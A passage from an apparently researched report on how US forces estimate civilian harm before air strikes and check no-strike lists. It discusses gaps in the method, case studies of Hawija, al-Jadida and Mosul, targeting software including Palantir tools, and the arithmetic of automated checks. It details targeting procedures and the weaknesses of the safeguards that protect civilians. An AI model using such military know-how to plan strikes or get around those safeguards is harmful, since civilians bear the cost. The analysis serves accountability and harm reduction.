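The warehouse is a target because it contains rockets, which may explode when the weapon hits. The estimate of 3 doesn't account for that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude secondary explosions because nobody can consistently measure or predict them, but tell commanders to stay aware of the additional risk. For a weapons store near houses, secondary explosions could easily be the largest part of the danger.

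The method also leaves out people whom planners could not reasonably have expected, such as pedestrians and drivers passing the warehouse. Analysts should count a crowd they can predict, such as one at a football match. A regular queue at a clinic falls between these cases, because analysts can predict it only if they know the clinic's timetable.

Analysts assume that the weapon and its guidance will work as designed. They make no allowance for malfunctions, unknown delivery errors or changes a crew makes to the plan. The standard tables are also based on rolling ground and soft soil. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the true radius can be significantly larger than the published one on flat, open ground, so a low estimate in a desert may deserve less confidence than the same estimate in hilly farmland.

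Some weapons fall outside the method. The instruction does not require a formal estimate for direct-fire weapons on the ground, such as tank guns and heavy machine guns, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reason that the danger from these weapons comes from where the rounds land rather than from each round's explosive power. The law of war still applies to them. Nuclear weapons are also excluded, and in 2015 there was no joint method for cyber operations, whose effects may spread through a network rather than over a physical area.

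The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders not to treat the values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and say that nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. Defense Daily quotes the researcher Larry Lewis as saying that predicted and actual outcomes differ.

### Old images and quick estimates

Imagery may be up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, so it can comply with the rule and still miss recent changes. If a clinic opened last month, an image taken 60 days ago would comply but show an empty building. Analysts must explain the additional risk to the commander if they have nothing newer than 90 days, but they have no such duty when a newer image is already out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that the rule does not require anyone to refresh the database or the estimate's graphic on the same schedule.

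When time is short, a "field" estimate can replace the formal one. A forward observer, an aircrew or a controller who directs air strikes usually makes it and passes it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that may increase risk. They want field estimates to use the same concepts and tables as formal ones, with a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain. Level 4, which depends on knowing how neighbouring buildings are built, is typically not allowed in field estimates.

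Analysts who make formal estimates have taken a course and then shown at their own command that they can estimate accurately under supervision. The course took five days in 2021, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021). The syllabus also dates the C edition of the instruction to 9 April 2018.

Moving targets are harder still to assess. If the rockets leave the warehouse on a truck, the estimate depends on how far the truck is from the nearest house when the weapon detonates, which nobody knows in advance. Analysts can instead draw the radius around each house along the route, which is simple geometry. The estimate is low if they are reasonably confident that the truck will be outside all these areas at detonation, but that still depends on a guess about what the driver will do.

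Henry, a US Army captain, argues in *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem* that the method can't deal adequately with such cases because its designers had stationary targets in mind, such as buildings that analysts can identify on satellite images. He also doubts that forces in a large war could give every strike the same care, because a formal estimate takes so long. He proposes using narrow AI to update the estimate while a drone is watching the target. That would help with a truck or a crowd that the drone can see, but protecting the patients inside the clinic would still depend on someone having recorded that the building is a clinic.

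## How well estimates have matched what happened

A program that follows the US method perfectly will also copy any errors in it, so its speed is useful only if the method is accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff take the method's data from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. These are good sources for estimating the radius of a weapon's effects, but they are much less help in judging whether a prediction of three casualties on a street will be right, because that also depends on who is there.

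Researchers can check the estimates through calibration, which means comparing predictions with results. They could take all the strikes for which analysts predicted two casualties, for instance, and see whether the average was close to two. In 2010 the Joint Staff's own Joint Civilian Casualty Study called for validating the estimates with real-world data, according to Defense Daily. In 2018 Larry Lewis, who had worked on that study, co-wrote a follow-on which found that the formal process had "never been calibrated with real world data". Lewis and his colleagues allowed that the method might overstate the danger in some situations, and argued that correcting it would then give commanders more freedom to act.

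In early 2021 US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that the methodology is "a deliberate process employed by trained analysts" and not an algorithm. That description doesn't show how often the estimates are right. The Joint Chiefs had revised the instruction three times by then, but the revisions don't show that anyone had compared predictions with outcomes. When Defense Daily asked Lewis how effective the military's automated estimating tool was, he replied that "we don't really have an answer". He said the lack of calibration was because no office championed the work and it had no dedicated funding.

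The US Department of Defense's 2022 *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* provided for cells to assess the harm from operations more effectively. Their findings could supply the missing data on actual harm, but someone would need to compare them with the estimates analysts made before the strikes.

Without a calibration study, the best public evidence comes from individual strikes that went badly wrong. These strikes show how estimates fail but not how often, because investigators look hardest at the worst cases.

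### Hawija: an estimate of zero

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a pair of sheds in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State group (ISIS) was making vehicle bombs for suicide attacks. The Netherlands belonged to the US-led coalition against ISIS, and an American commander was responsible for approving the target. Planners had calculated that no civilians would be hurt. At least 70 died, according to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), the commission of inquiry the Dutch government set up. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation whose researchers and partners interviewed 119 people affected by the strike, counts at least 85 deaths.

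The bombs had set off the explosives inside the sheds, more than 18,000 kilograms according to The Intercept (2022). The commission's main conclusion was that the intelligence services had failed to notice such a large quantity. It also found that Dutch and US forces should have known that people lived as well as worked in the industrial zone around the sheds. Displaced families had moved in, so the population was higher than usual.

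Better intelligence alone would not have fixed the estimate, because the method leaves out secondary explosions. An analyst who knew about all 18,000 kilograms could only have added a warning in words.

Documents released to Dutch journalists show that military chiefs went ahead with the strike after hearing that its impact could be greater than the official estimate indicated (DutchNews, 2020). Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, found in the defence ministry's internal investigation that the Dutch officer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, who could veto strikes that broke Dutch rules, also knew this. The commission concluded that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk because he gave great weight to the threat from vehicle bombs, which often killed many civilians.

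That may be a serious argument about proportionality, but it is different from claiming that nobody will be hurt. The commission describes the proportionality rule as a ban on attacks that computer calculations show beforehand to be excessive. Additional Protocol I refers only to expected harm, and an officer who has heard that the damage could exceed the estimate has reason to expect more harm than the estimate gives.

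How the planners arrived at zero is also disputed. Central Command's chief of targets insisted in an email that his staff had followed the rules and spent hours on the estimate, according to The Intercept. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one member suspected that staff had spent those hours calculating until they reached zero and could carry out the attack. The member called the result a "paper reality".

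The evidence fits either account: planners may have removed the danger to civilians, or they may only have found assumptions that hid it. The commander would receive the same number in both cases. Levels 2 to 4 of the collateral damage estimate call for reworking a strike to reduce the expected harm. The Dutch moved the Hawija attack from 9 p.m. to midnight, and the commission that investigated it judged that they had acted carefully. But planners also had a strong reason to want an estimate of zero, because the coalition's targeting procedures included a "zero civilian casualties" criterion, which the commission's first report covers (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2025).

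### How the zero outlived the strike

The commander of the Dutch detachment suspected civilian deaths as soon as he saw the pilots' footage of the explosion. He told his contacts at the defence ministry in The Hague, and they agreed to gather more information, partly by sending an aircraft back over the area the next morning. When the commission asked for the video from that flight, the ministry replied that staff had judged it not worth keeping and had recorded over it. In March 2025, three days after a newspaper questioned this account, the defence minister told the commission that the video had turned up at Leeuwarden air base.

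The video showed that the explosion had damaged or destroyed buildings far beyond the two sheds, across the industrial zone and in parts of the neighbouring residential districts. On 3 June 2015, anyone who compared the video with the estimate could have seen that the estimate was wrong. The Dutch government did not publicly take responsibility until November 2019.

Even so, video from an aircraft can't show people buried under rubble. PAX needed interviews and repeated visits to reach its figure, and it was still sending researchers to Hawija in early 2025. A calibration study that relied on video alone would probably record many harmful strikes as harmless, making the estimates look more accurate than they are.

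### Al-Jadida: no fresh estimate

On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in the al-Jadida district of west Mosul to kill two ISIS snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted there, killing more than 100 civilians inside. Defense Daily based its account on the Defense Department's 2017 findings and on files that Central Command released later.

No one made even an informal collateral damage estimate for the building just before the strike. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, said this was because Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of the building and in immediate danger from the snipers, and because earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. But bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the files conflict on whether Central Command had received information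 about a high risk to civilians.

A quick estimate alone probably wouldn't have saved them. Suppose the building had 6,000 square feet of floor space and an analyst applied the night-time density from the warehouse example, 3 people per 1,000 square feet (both figures are invented). The estimate would have been 18 people. To reach 100, the analyst would have needed a density of about 17 people per 1,000 square feet, which nobody would choose for an ordinary house without knowing that a crowd was sheltering in it.

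Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who investigated the strike, concluded that Richardson did not know about the civilians and would not have approved the attack if he had. At Hawija, however, an analyst could have known where every resident was and still reported zero expected civilian casualties, because the method treats people outside the bomb's own radius as safe.

John Emery, who has written on the ethics of algorithmic targeting, judged al-Jadida more harshly, telling Defense Daily that US forces had killed the civilians negligently by failing to make a proper estimate and "assuming away" a high probability of harm in a dense city. Richardson's strongest argument is that the threat was urgent. His claim that the building was empty is the weakest part of his defence, because the evidence for it was at least two days old and people in the neighbourhood were fleeing or hiding from the fighting.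 A rule requiring staff to make an estimate, however little time they have, would at least have made someone consider who was inside.

### A seven-week-old estimate

Another strike in Mosul shows how an estimate can go out of date. On 22 March 2016 Dutch aircraft bombed a building that the coalition believed was temporary housing for ISIS members and their families. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) gives the results of an internal investigation into the civilian deaths. The ISIS members appeared to have left by the time of the attack. Two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing, and nobody in the building survived, according to an account of the investigation in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy.

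Central Command had made its estimate seven weeks before the strike, and the intelligence behind it may have been older. An image taken on the day of the estimate would have been 49 days old at the time of the strike, well within the 90-day limit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates "perishable" in the 2015 edition, but how quickly they go out of date depends on the place, and seven weeks is a very long time in a city under bombardment.

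A new estimate could have counted the two families, but it would not necessarily have shown that the reason for the attack had gone, because that is part of target identification. Staff needed to repeat both the estimate and the identification check.

The Dutch ministry's investigators recommended that the Netherlands agree with future coalition partners that it will be told immediately of any report of civilian deaths from a Dutch strike. They also suggested following local media after an attack, in addition to the usual damage assessment. Both measures would help with calibration, because a command can't correct an estimate if it doesn't know that people died.

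### When the target is wrong

All three of these strikes hit the buildings that planners meant to hit. According to the footnote in the 2015 edition, most incidents come instead from misidentified targets. If so, even perfect estimates would prevent only a minority of incidents. The footnote gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how reliable the claim is. The claim also concerns incidents rather than deaths, so the Hawija strike counts the same as a strike that kills one person.

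In 2021, Lewis pointed to another pattern, a "systematic problem" of strikes on buildings that cause casualties the people approving them did not anticipate. The two claims are compatible if, for example, misidentification causes more incidents overall but hidden occupants cause more of the incidents in cities. Deciding between them would require the kind of data Lewis has been asking for.

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, go further than most in classifying how civilians come to harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* draws on the analysis of several thousand incidents and separates harm to people near a real target from harm to people whom forces mistake for the target. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that precision weapons don't help in the second case, because the weapon accurately hits the wrong target. A precise casualty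 estimate doesn't help in that case either.

Mistakes in matching a threat to a location are especially hard to catch with an estimate. In an incident from the Iraq war that began in 2003, a pilot connected information about a threat with the wrong location and attacked a place where civilians and friendly troops were. Lewis and Ilachinski call this a misassociation. The description of the threat and any estimate for the place it referred to may both have been correct.

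Their work in Afghanistan, where CNA analysed incidents while the war was going on, turned up problems with air strikes that no radius table would reveal:

- **Crowds in the open.** Commanders had told forces to take more care when bombing residential compounds. Crews did so, but several strikes still hit gatherings of people outdoors.
- **Self-defence that went on too long.** Troops under fire called in aircraft, and the attacks sometimes continued after the danger had passed, without the approval that a planned strike would have needed.
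- **Second strikes.** When a first attack had not worked, forces attacked again without an adequate new estimate and hit people who had come to help the wounded.

The coalition changed its guidance in response to this work, and civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. They were assessing the results of CNA's own advice, and other things in the war were changing too. But harm per operation also fell when CNA could measure it, so fewer operations can't fully explain the decline. The improvement came from studying outcomes and then changing what soldiers did, and it didn't require faster calculation.

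CNA's main measure was the share of strikes that harmed civilians. It is useful for spotting trends, and in January 2011 it alerted the coalition to a rise in several types of operation. But it counts a strike that injures one person the same as one that kills 70. It also doesn't involve the casualty estimates, so a low rate of harm doesn't show that a force's predictions are accurate.

### What faster calculation would change

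To test the estimates themselves, researchers would need a record of each estimate and its inputs, a record of how the crew carried out the attack, and a reliable account of what happened on the ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already say that staff should document quick field estimates for later review. With all three sources, researchers could correct the inputs and rerun each estimate. If the new result matched the outcome, the inputs were at fault. If it didn't, either the method was at fault or the weapon didn't perform as planned.

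Outcomes exist only for strikes that went ahead, and a high estimate makes approval harder to get, so researchers would learn much more about low estimates than high ones. Fortunately, it is more important to check the low estimates, because commanders rely on them to approve attacks.

The known cases already give a rough idea of where speed would help.

| What went wrong | Case | Would a faster estimate help? |
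|---|---|---|
| The occupants changed after the estimate | Mosul, 2016 | Yes, if someone has looked at the building again |
| Staff made no new estimate before attacking | Al-Jadida, 2017, and second strikes in Afghanistan | Partly, because it also needs a current headcount |
| Explosives at the target spread the damage | Hawija, 2015 | No, because the method leaves them out |
| The pilot attacked the wrong place | Misassociation in Iraq | No, because the estimate may be correct for somewhere else |

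Software can help with the first two rows. A program that produces an estimate in seconds could run again before every attack, including a second strike. Lewis and Ilachinski also propose software that compares the images behind an estimate with newer ones and flags differences, such as extra vehicles near a building. That would improve the estimate's inputs as well as its speed. It would still miss people who had been indoors all along if they left no sign outside, and the same would have been true at al-Jadida.

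Faster software could make false zeros more likely by letting planners try more versions of a strike plan. Suppose a strike would endanger civilians, but each version of the plan has a 10% chance of being wrongly estimated at zero because of an error in the data or assumptions. If planners try ten versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one comes out at zero is about 65% (1 minus 0.9 to the tenth power). These figures are invented, and in practice the versions would share many of the same errors. But planners who pick the lowest of many estimates will tend to pick plans whose risks were missed, even if they are acting in good faith. An approving officer who sees only the chosen plan can't tell how many versions were tried before it, so the software should show all the others too.

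## Software for estimates and list checks before language models

In the weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Air Force planners were learning to use a program they called Bugsplat. It had been approved about two months earlier, according to The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003), and had just been given the more formal name Fast Assessment Strike Tool – Collateral Damage (FAST-CD). Planners had traditionally drawn a circle around a target to show a bomb's estimated blast effect, then looked for civilians inside it. Bugsplat instead drew an irregular blob that resembled a squashed insect.

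FAST-CD drew the blob from the type and size of the bomb, the aircraft dropping it, the altitude, and the terrain or objects at the target. A run took five to ten minutes. Planners decided what to do about any civilian buildings inside the blob, and could change the plan and run the program again. If they still had doubts, they could refer the strike to the Joint Warfare Analysis Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, which had developed the program and had more sophisticated tools. A referral took at least four hours, so it was little use against a missile launcher that might drive away in twenty minutes.

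A more precise shape can make planners more or less cautious, because it may include a house that the circle missed or leave out one that the circle covered. Officials told The Seattle Times that the program could sometimes embolden commanders to order bigger bombs than they would have used with cruder models. Brigadier General Kelvin Coppock, intelligence director of Air Combat Command, said it would let forces attack "with confidence that we're not going to cause collateral damage". Nobody had yet used the program in a war, so he had no combat results to check that claim against.

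Once the war began, software mattered most for targets that nobody had planned for. ICRC's *Computer Modelling in Collateral Damage* reproduces an interview in which a US Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that staff had estimated the harm from every pre-planned strike many months before the fighting. Staff also made estimates for targets that emerged during the war, but they did so very quickly, using software that modelled the effects.

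Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, interviewed Master Sergeant Douglas Frickey, whose team estimated collateral damage around the clock at the coalition's air operations centre. Frickey said the team used several computer models, but he didn't consider estimation a true science, and the only training available was on the job. When an estimate was high, the team's report went up the chain of command, sometimes as far as the Secretary of Defense.

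Brigadier General Charles Dunlap, the senior Air Force lawyer at Langley Air Force Base, told The Seattle Times that commanders could not "abdicate to computers" decisions that depend on their own judgement. He also expected the programs to make commanders more accountable, because there would be a record of the options and commanders would have to explain any departure from a program's advice.

### From one program to a suite

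The joint method in the 2015 edition uses radii rather than blobs. A radius is cruder, but an analyst can look it up in a printed table and check it with a ruler. The main programs today combine these tables with maps, imagery and weapons data. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, an account of fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), describes three that work together.

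An analyst first opens the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE), which measures exact three-dimensional coordinates from imagery, a process called mensuration. From DIEE, the analyst can use the JMEM Weaponeering System (JWS), which predicts a weapon's effect on the target, and the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool (DCiDE), which estimates harm to civilians. DIEE then produces the graphics and sends them to the databases.

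| Program | What goes in | What it works out | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-CD | Bomb, aircraft, altitude, terrain or objects | The shape of the likely damage | Finding the civilians inside the shape and deciding what to do about them |
| DIEE | Imagery | Precise coordinates and graphics | Deciding which building is the target and what it is for |
| JWS | Data on weapons, delivery accuracy and the target's vulnerability | The likely effect on the target | Deciding what effect the commander needs |
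| DCiDE | Weapons-effects data and the analyst's own entries | The collateral damage estimate and safety distances for friendly troops | Identifying nearby buildings and judging who is in them |

Public accounts of DCiDE don't list its individual input fields. A 2019 Air Force document quoted by Defense Daily says the joint community "has mandated use" of the tool for estimating harm from kinetic weapons, which work by physical force. Central Command told the same publication that such systems need "direct input from trained analysts". In fiscal year 2025, developers updated DCiDE to follow the 2024 edition of the instruction, 3160.01E, according to DOT&E.

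Combining the programs removes a common source of mistakes, because nobody has to retype coordinates from one screen into another. But a mistake in the first program, such as an outline of the wrong warehouse, then carries through to the rest.

### What accreditation covers

The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME), which dates from 1968, publishes the radius tables. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff make it responsible for validating any tool, source or method that staff use to calculate or display a collateral effects radius. It also accredits tools that estimate shielding, the protection that a wall or hill gives whatever is behind it.

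Ordinary mapping software can test whether a wall shields a house by checking whether a straight line from the explosion to the house crosses the wall. Shielding needs special attention because, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff footnote, this line-of-sight analysis may not accurately reproduce the effects of the weapon and its fuse. Blast can travel around a wall, for example, so a house that is out of sight of the explosion may still be in danger. Without accreditation, a unit could buy a good mapping program and use it to wrongly remove houses from an estimate.

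The Joint Staff oversees the development of automated tools so that the software, training and policy match. This matters because a program that still follows an old edition of the policy will keep producing estimates that look valid.

In a student guide for the Joint Targeting School, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that every measured coordinate should come with an estimate of its error, normally the distance that covers 90% of cases. If that estimate is 5 metres, the true position should be within 5 metres of the measured one about nine times in ten. When the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency validates software for measuring coordinates, it checks how accurate these error estimates are in a range of situations. The casualty estimates have never had an equivalent test, as the Joint Staff's own researchers complained.

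The physical models behind the estimates are improving, though. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that nobody had characterised the danger from flying debris. In fiscal year 2025 JTCG/ME set off munitions in the ground and underneath a two-storey structure, and measured the debris and the effects on people and buildings nearby. DOT&E reports that DCiDE and JWS use methods based on these data. Analysts can use such tests to estimate how far debris will fly, but not how many people are in a building.

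JTCG/ME also runs a database of past strikes, the Joint Battle Damage Assessment Repository. Staff add mission reports, weapons data and video from Central Command and Africa Command, partly so that engineers can check the weaponeering tools against real attacks. The database could provide some of the records needed for a calibration study, including how a crew carried out each attack, but the study would still need a reliable count of the dead and injured.

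Accreditation therefore establishes only whether a program handles weapons effects properly. An accredited program would still leave out the people who queue at a clinic on Tuesdays unless someone had entered them.

### The list check as an algorithm

A list check is much simpler to program than an estimate. In outline it has four steps:

1. **Match the identity.** The program looks for the target's identification number on the no-strike list, including any suffix that separates a building from the base around it.
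2. **Search the area.** It draws a radius around the target, or a margin around the target's outline, and finds every listed site that overlaps the area.
3. **Return the conflicts.** It displays each site's name, function and distance.
4. **Block or warn.** It either stops the target from moving to the next stage or shows a warning and lets the user continue.

The fourth step should depend on which of the first two found the conflict. If the target itself is on the no-strike list, the program should block it until someone with authority changes its status. If the clinic is merely near the warehouse, a warning is more appropriate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a lawful target near a protected site may still be attacked, but the commander must weigh the expected harm. A program that blocked every target near a protected site would stop almost every strike in a town, and staff would soon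 demand a way around it.

A program also needs to distinguish a search that found no conflicts from one that never finished. If the connection to the list fails and the screen stays blank, the user could mistake that for a clear result. A safer program blocks the target until a search has finished.

All four steps can run as intended and still miss the clinic because the records contain errors. Suppose the search radius is 110 metres and the clinic's nearest wall is 95 metres from the warehouse, but the clinic's recorded outline is 20 metres too far north. The program calculates a distance of 115 metres and returns nothing. A 20-metre error in the other direction can cause a false alarm by making a clinic 125 metres away appear to be 105 metres away.

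The usual remedy is a buffer. If the program adds 20 metres to the radius, it finds the clinic again, but the circle covers about 40% more ground (130² ÷ 110² ≈ 1.4) and, where protected sites are evenly spread, produces about 40% more warnings. MIDB, the US database of foreign sites, has a field for coordinate accuracy, so a program could add a small buffer for a well-measured clinic and a large one for a doubtful record. No reasonable buffer will catch a gross error. If a clerk enters a latitude of 34 degrees 30 minutes as 34.30 degrees instead of 34.50, the clinic moves about 22 kilometres.

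A record with only a centre point can cause the same kind of miss, so developers have to allow for both points and outlines. *Geometry-Based Collateral Concern Candidate*, from the technical documentation of Palantir, a US company that sells data software to armed forces, defines one data type for protected sites with outlines and another for sites with only points. If a developer connected the search only to the first type, it would miss every site recorded only as a point.

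A program can treat a point as a disc. A disc with a radius of 25 metres would cover the clinic, which is 50 metres long. It would be too small for a hospital complex 300 metres long whose centre is 200 metres from the warehouse. If one end of the complex faces the warehouse, the nearest ward is 50 metres away, but the edge of the disc is 175 metres away, so the search misses the hospital. The program could use larger discs for sites with a hospital's function code, but this would cause more false alarms around small hospitals.

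The identification number in MIDB is called a basic encyclopedia (BE) number. According to the student guide by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, many targets that staff identify during combat don't have one, and units that lack a common plan may invent their own. The guide warns that this can create confusion about which targets forces are striking and even lead to targeting errors. Mobile targets usually can't have a standard number.

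Suppose a unit sees men carrying crates into a clinic and nominates the building as a weapons store under a new number. The no-strike list has the clinic under its old number, so the identity match finds nothing. The area search finds the clinic at a distance of zero metres, but if the program treats every area search result as a neighbour of the target, it will warn the user about a clinic beside the target without showing that the clinic is the target.

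A better rule would compare the two outlines. When they largely coincide, the program should treat the records as the same building and block the target, regardless of the numbers. When a small outline sits inside a much larger one, the protected site may be a clinic on an army base, and a person needs to review the case.

Names are less reliable than numbers or outlines, so they work better for sorting results than for ruling them out. English-speaking clerks might enter the same Arabic name as Al-Noor, Al Nour or An-Nur. A search for one exact spelling would miss the other two, and a looser search might return every clinic of that name in the province.

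### Why distance is not enough for a restricted target

A target on the restricted target list (RTL) is a valid military target, so finding it on the list doesn't determine whether a strike can go ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe restrictions as limits on "specified means of engagement", so a restriction may rule out one way of attacking a target and leave another open.

Take a fuel depot that a command has restricted because a fire would pollute a river. A distance search finds the depot at zero metres whatever the plan is. To be useful, the program has to compare the plan with the terms of the entry:

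- Is the restriction still in force?
- Does the proposed method fall under it?
- If so, who can approve an exception?
- Has that person approved this particular plan?

If the plan is to cut the depot's communications without damaging its tanks, the program might find that the restriction doesn't apply. If the plan involves explosives, the program should hold the target until the named authority approves it. It shouldn't accept last month's approval for a different method, or approval from an officer whose authority covers another area.

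A fixed-rule program can handle most of these questions very well, provided that someone has entered the restriction in a form it can test. A restriction such as "No attack before 1 June without the joint force commander's approval" is easy to turn into a rule. The program would need to predict damage before it could apply "Avoid significant damage to the river", so for such an entry it should report that a person must decide.

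Distance still matters in one respect, because an RTL entry names the authority who can approve effects on the target as well as attacks on it. A strike on another target 40 metres from the depot could unintentionally set the depot's fuel alight. A thorough program would therefore also search for restricted targets near the aimpoint and apply the depot's conditions to the strike's expected effects.

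Palantir's *Targeting Area* links a geographical area to separate records for collateral damage guidance and for the authority to approve attacks. In Palantir's *Collateral Concern List*, one protected site can be on many lists, and each list can refer to its own guidance. This is more flexible than a single list, but two lists may give different instructions for the same building. The command still has to decide which instruction to follow, and the stricter one is the safe default.

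### From map overlays to adjustable searches

For much of the past two decades, the main ways staff could use a no-strike list on a computer were to query its records or display them on a map.

The Joint Targeting Toolbox was a set of programs for targeting tasks. *Joint Targeting Toolbox Successfully Integrated at JEFX 2006* (AFRL, 2006) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the toolbox and trained more than 170 people to use it for an exercise in Nevada. A user who queries a database sets the terms, such as all medical sites in a district, and receives every matching record. The user has to choose the right terms, because a query for medical codes won't return a school.

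Later products have often provided a new interface to the same records. *Bullseye* (2023), a brochure from the US defence contractor CACI, describes a web-based targeting program that works with both MIDB and the Joint Targeting Toolbox.

The Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (JADOCS) helps different parts of a force coordinate their attacks. It grew out of a project that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, sponsored in the late 1990s. Users of the earlier system could see one another's targets on a shared network, so the Army and special operations forces knew what the Air Force was about to attack. In software of this kind, the no-strike list can be an overlay, a layer of symbols on the same map as the targets.

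An overlay is good at showing users things they didn't think to search for. A user looking at the warehouse might notice a school symbol and a refugee camp down the road. But somebody has to look, and the layer has to be switched on and up to date. On a map at 1:50,000, the 95 metres between the warehouse and the clinic wall come to less than 2 millimetres, so the two symbols would probably overlap. Without an automatic search, the user has to compare locations by eye, and there may be no record that anyone did.

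Palantir's Collateral Concern Check makes the search a required step. Palantir engineer Arnav Jagasia explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the program searches within a radius of the proposed target and always compares the area with the no-strike list, along with any other data sets the customer chooses. The customer also sets the radius and the number of times the check runs during the targeting process.

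The choice of settings can decide whether the clinic appears. A search within 90 metres of the warehouse returns no listed sites, but widening it to 100 metres returns the clinic if the list holds its outline. If the clinic opened last month and isn't on the no-strike list yet, no search of the list will return it at any radius, but a second data set from aid groups might include it. If the command adds the clinic on Tuesday, after a check on Monday, it will appear only if the check is repeated just before the strike.

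This flexibility makes sense, since a radius that suits a desert may be unsuitable in a city. But it also means that a check can be marked complete after a search of only 10 metres against last week's list. An approving officer needs to see the radius, the data sets and the time of the last search next to the result, and to know who chose them.

Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's wider targeting program, describes several features that would help with estimates and list checks. Users can connect the no-strike list, set warnings about the age of the intelligence, require extra approvals for sensitive targets, and keep a log of changes to each target. But a command has to configure the approvals, and the brochure gives no error rates. Palantir's *Collateral Concerns* overstates what these checks can do when it calls them an assessment "used to ensure" that attacks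 do not cause unacceptable harm. A radius search can find recorded sites within a chosen distance, but it can't ensure anything about the people inside them.

Palantir's engineers accept that the no-strike list can be out of date. The company offers AI tools that search photographs, documents and social media for signs of civilians, and a user can confirm or reject each finding before the check uses it.

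How much time this software saves depends on what is causing the delay. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike an ISIS target in Syria. He blamed policy, saying commanders wanted complete certainty that some strikes would harm no civilians. Cutting a search from an hour to four seconds would hardly have shortened that wait. Faster searches matter far more when a force has thousands of targets and too few people to check them.

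### What full coverage buys

Armed forces are planning for those numbers. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the London defence research institute RUSI, quotes an unnamed European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands a day in a war with China.

An invented example shows what an automated list check would contribute. A force nominates 1,000 targets, of which 20 are protected sites, such as a school that analysts have mistaken for a barracks. The no-strike list includes 16 of the 20. Staff working by hand have time to check 95% of the targets, chosen without regard to risk, while a program checks them all. For simplicity, both find every listed site among the targets they check.

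Staff checking by hand catch 95% of the 16 listed sites, or 15.2 on average, and miss 4.8 sites in total, including 4 that are not on the list. The program catches all 16 listed sites and misses only the 4 unlisted ones. This saves just 0.8 more sites per 1,000 targets, because most of the misses come from gaps in the list.

Now suppose the force nominates 3,000 targets with the same proportions, so that 60 are protected and the list holds 48.

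| Method | Targets nominated | Targets checked | Protected sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1,000 | 950 | 4.8 |
| By program | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| By program | 3,000 | 3,000 | 12 |
| By hand, with the same staff | 3,000 | 950 | 44.8 |

Whether the program has made civilians safer depends on how many targets the force would have nominated without it. If the force would have nominated 3,000 anyway, the program cuts the misses from 44.8 to 12. But if commanders were holding the force to 1,000 targets because staff couldn't check any more, and the program lets them go to 3,000, the misses rise from 4.8 to 12. In that case, more than twice as many protected sites are at risk, even though the error rate per target falls slightly, from 0.48% to 0.4%.

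Deptula argues that the tools wouldn't apply in a war with China, because a senior commander would be in a deeply buried bunker with no civilians around. That may be true of the bunker, but he also expects infrastructure to be among the targets, and civilians often work in and live near power stations and ports. A list check that takes seconds is worth running on those targets.

The example leaves out one advantage of human checkers, which is that they can find protected sites that aren't on the list. A person looking at an image of the target may notice a playground or an ambulance. The 1,000 targets include 4 unlisted sites, and staff look at 3.8 of them on average. If they recognise 21% of those, they catch another 0.8 and miss as many sites as the program does. If they recognise half, they miss only 2.9 sites, clearly fewer than the program. A command that replaced the person with the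 program could therefore miss more protected sites, even though the program checks every target.

Both methods could be used together, with the program searching every target and people looking at the images, but people would also have to deal with the program's warnings. At 3,000 targets a day, if the program wrongly flagged 2% of the 2,940 legitimate targets, it would produce about 59 false alarms in addition to the 48 real matches. At ten minutes each, these 107 warnings would take nearly 18 hours of staff time a day, not counting the time needed to look at targets the program had cleared.

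Improving the list has a larger effect than any of this. If it held 18 of the 20 protected sites instead of 16, the program would miss 2 per 1,000 targets instead of 4, or 6 instead of 12 at the higher rate. Finding those two sites might take a phone call to an aid group or a new check of an old barracks, and the corrected records would help every later search.

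## Kunduz and Minab: what an automated list check would have caught

A protected site can have a correct entry on the no-strike list (NSL) that never reaches the people about to attack the site. The database can also describe the site as military, so a search of the list has nothing to match. The first problem is an undelivered record and the second is a wrong record.

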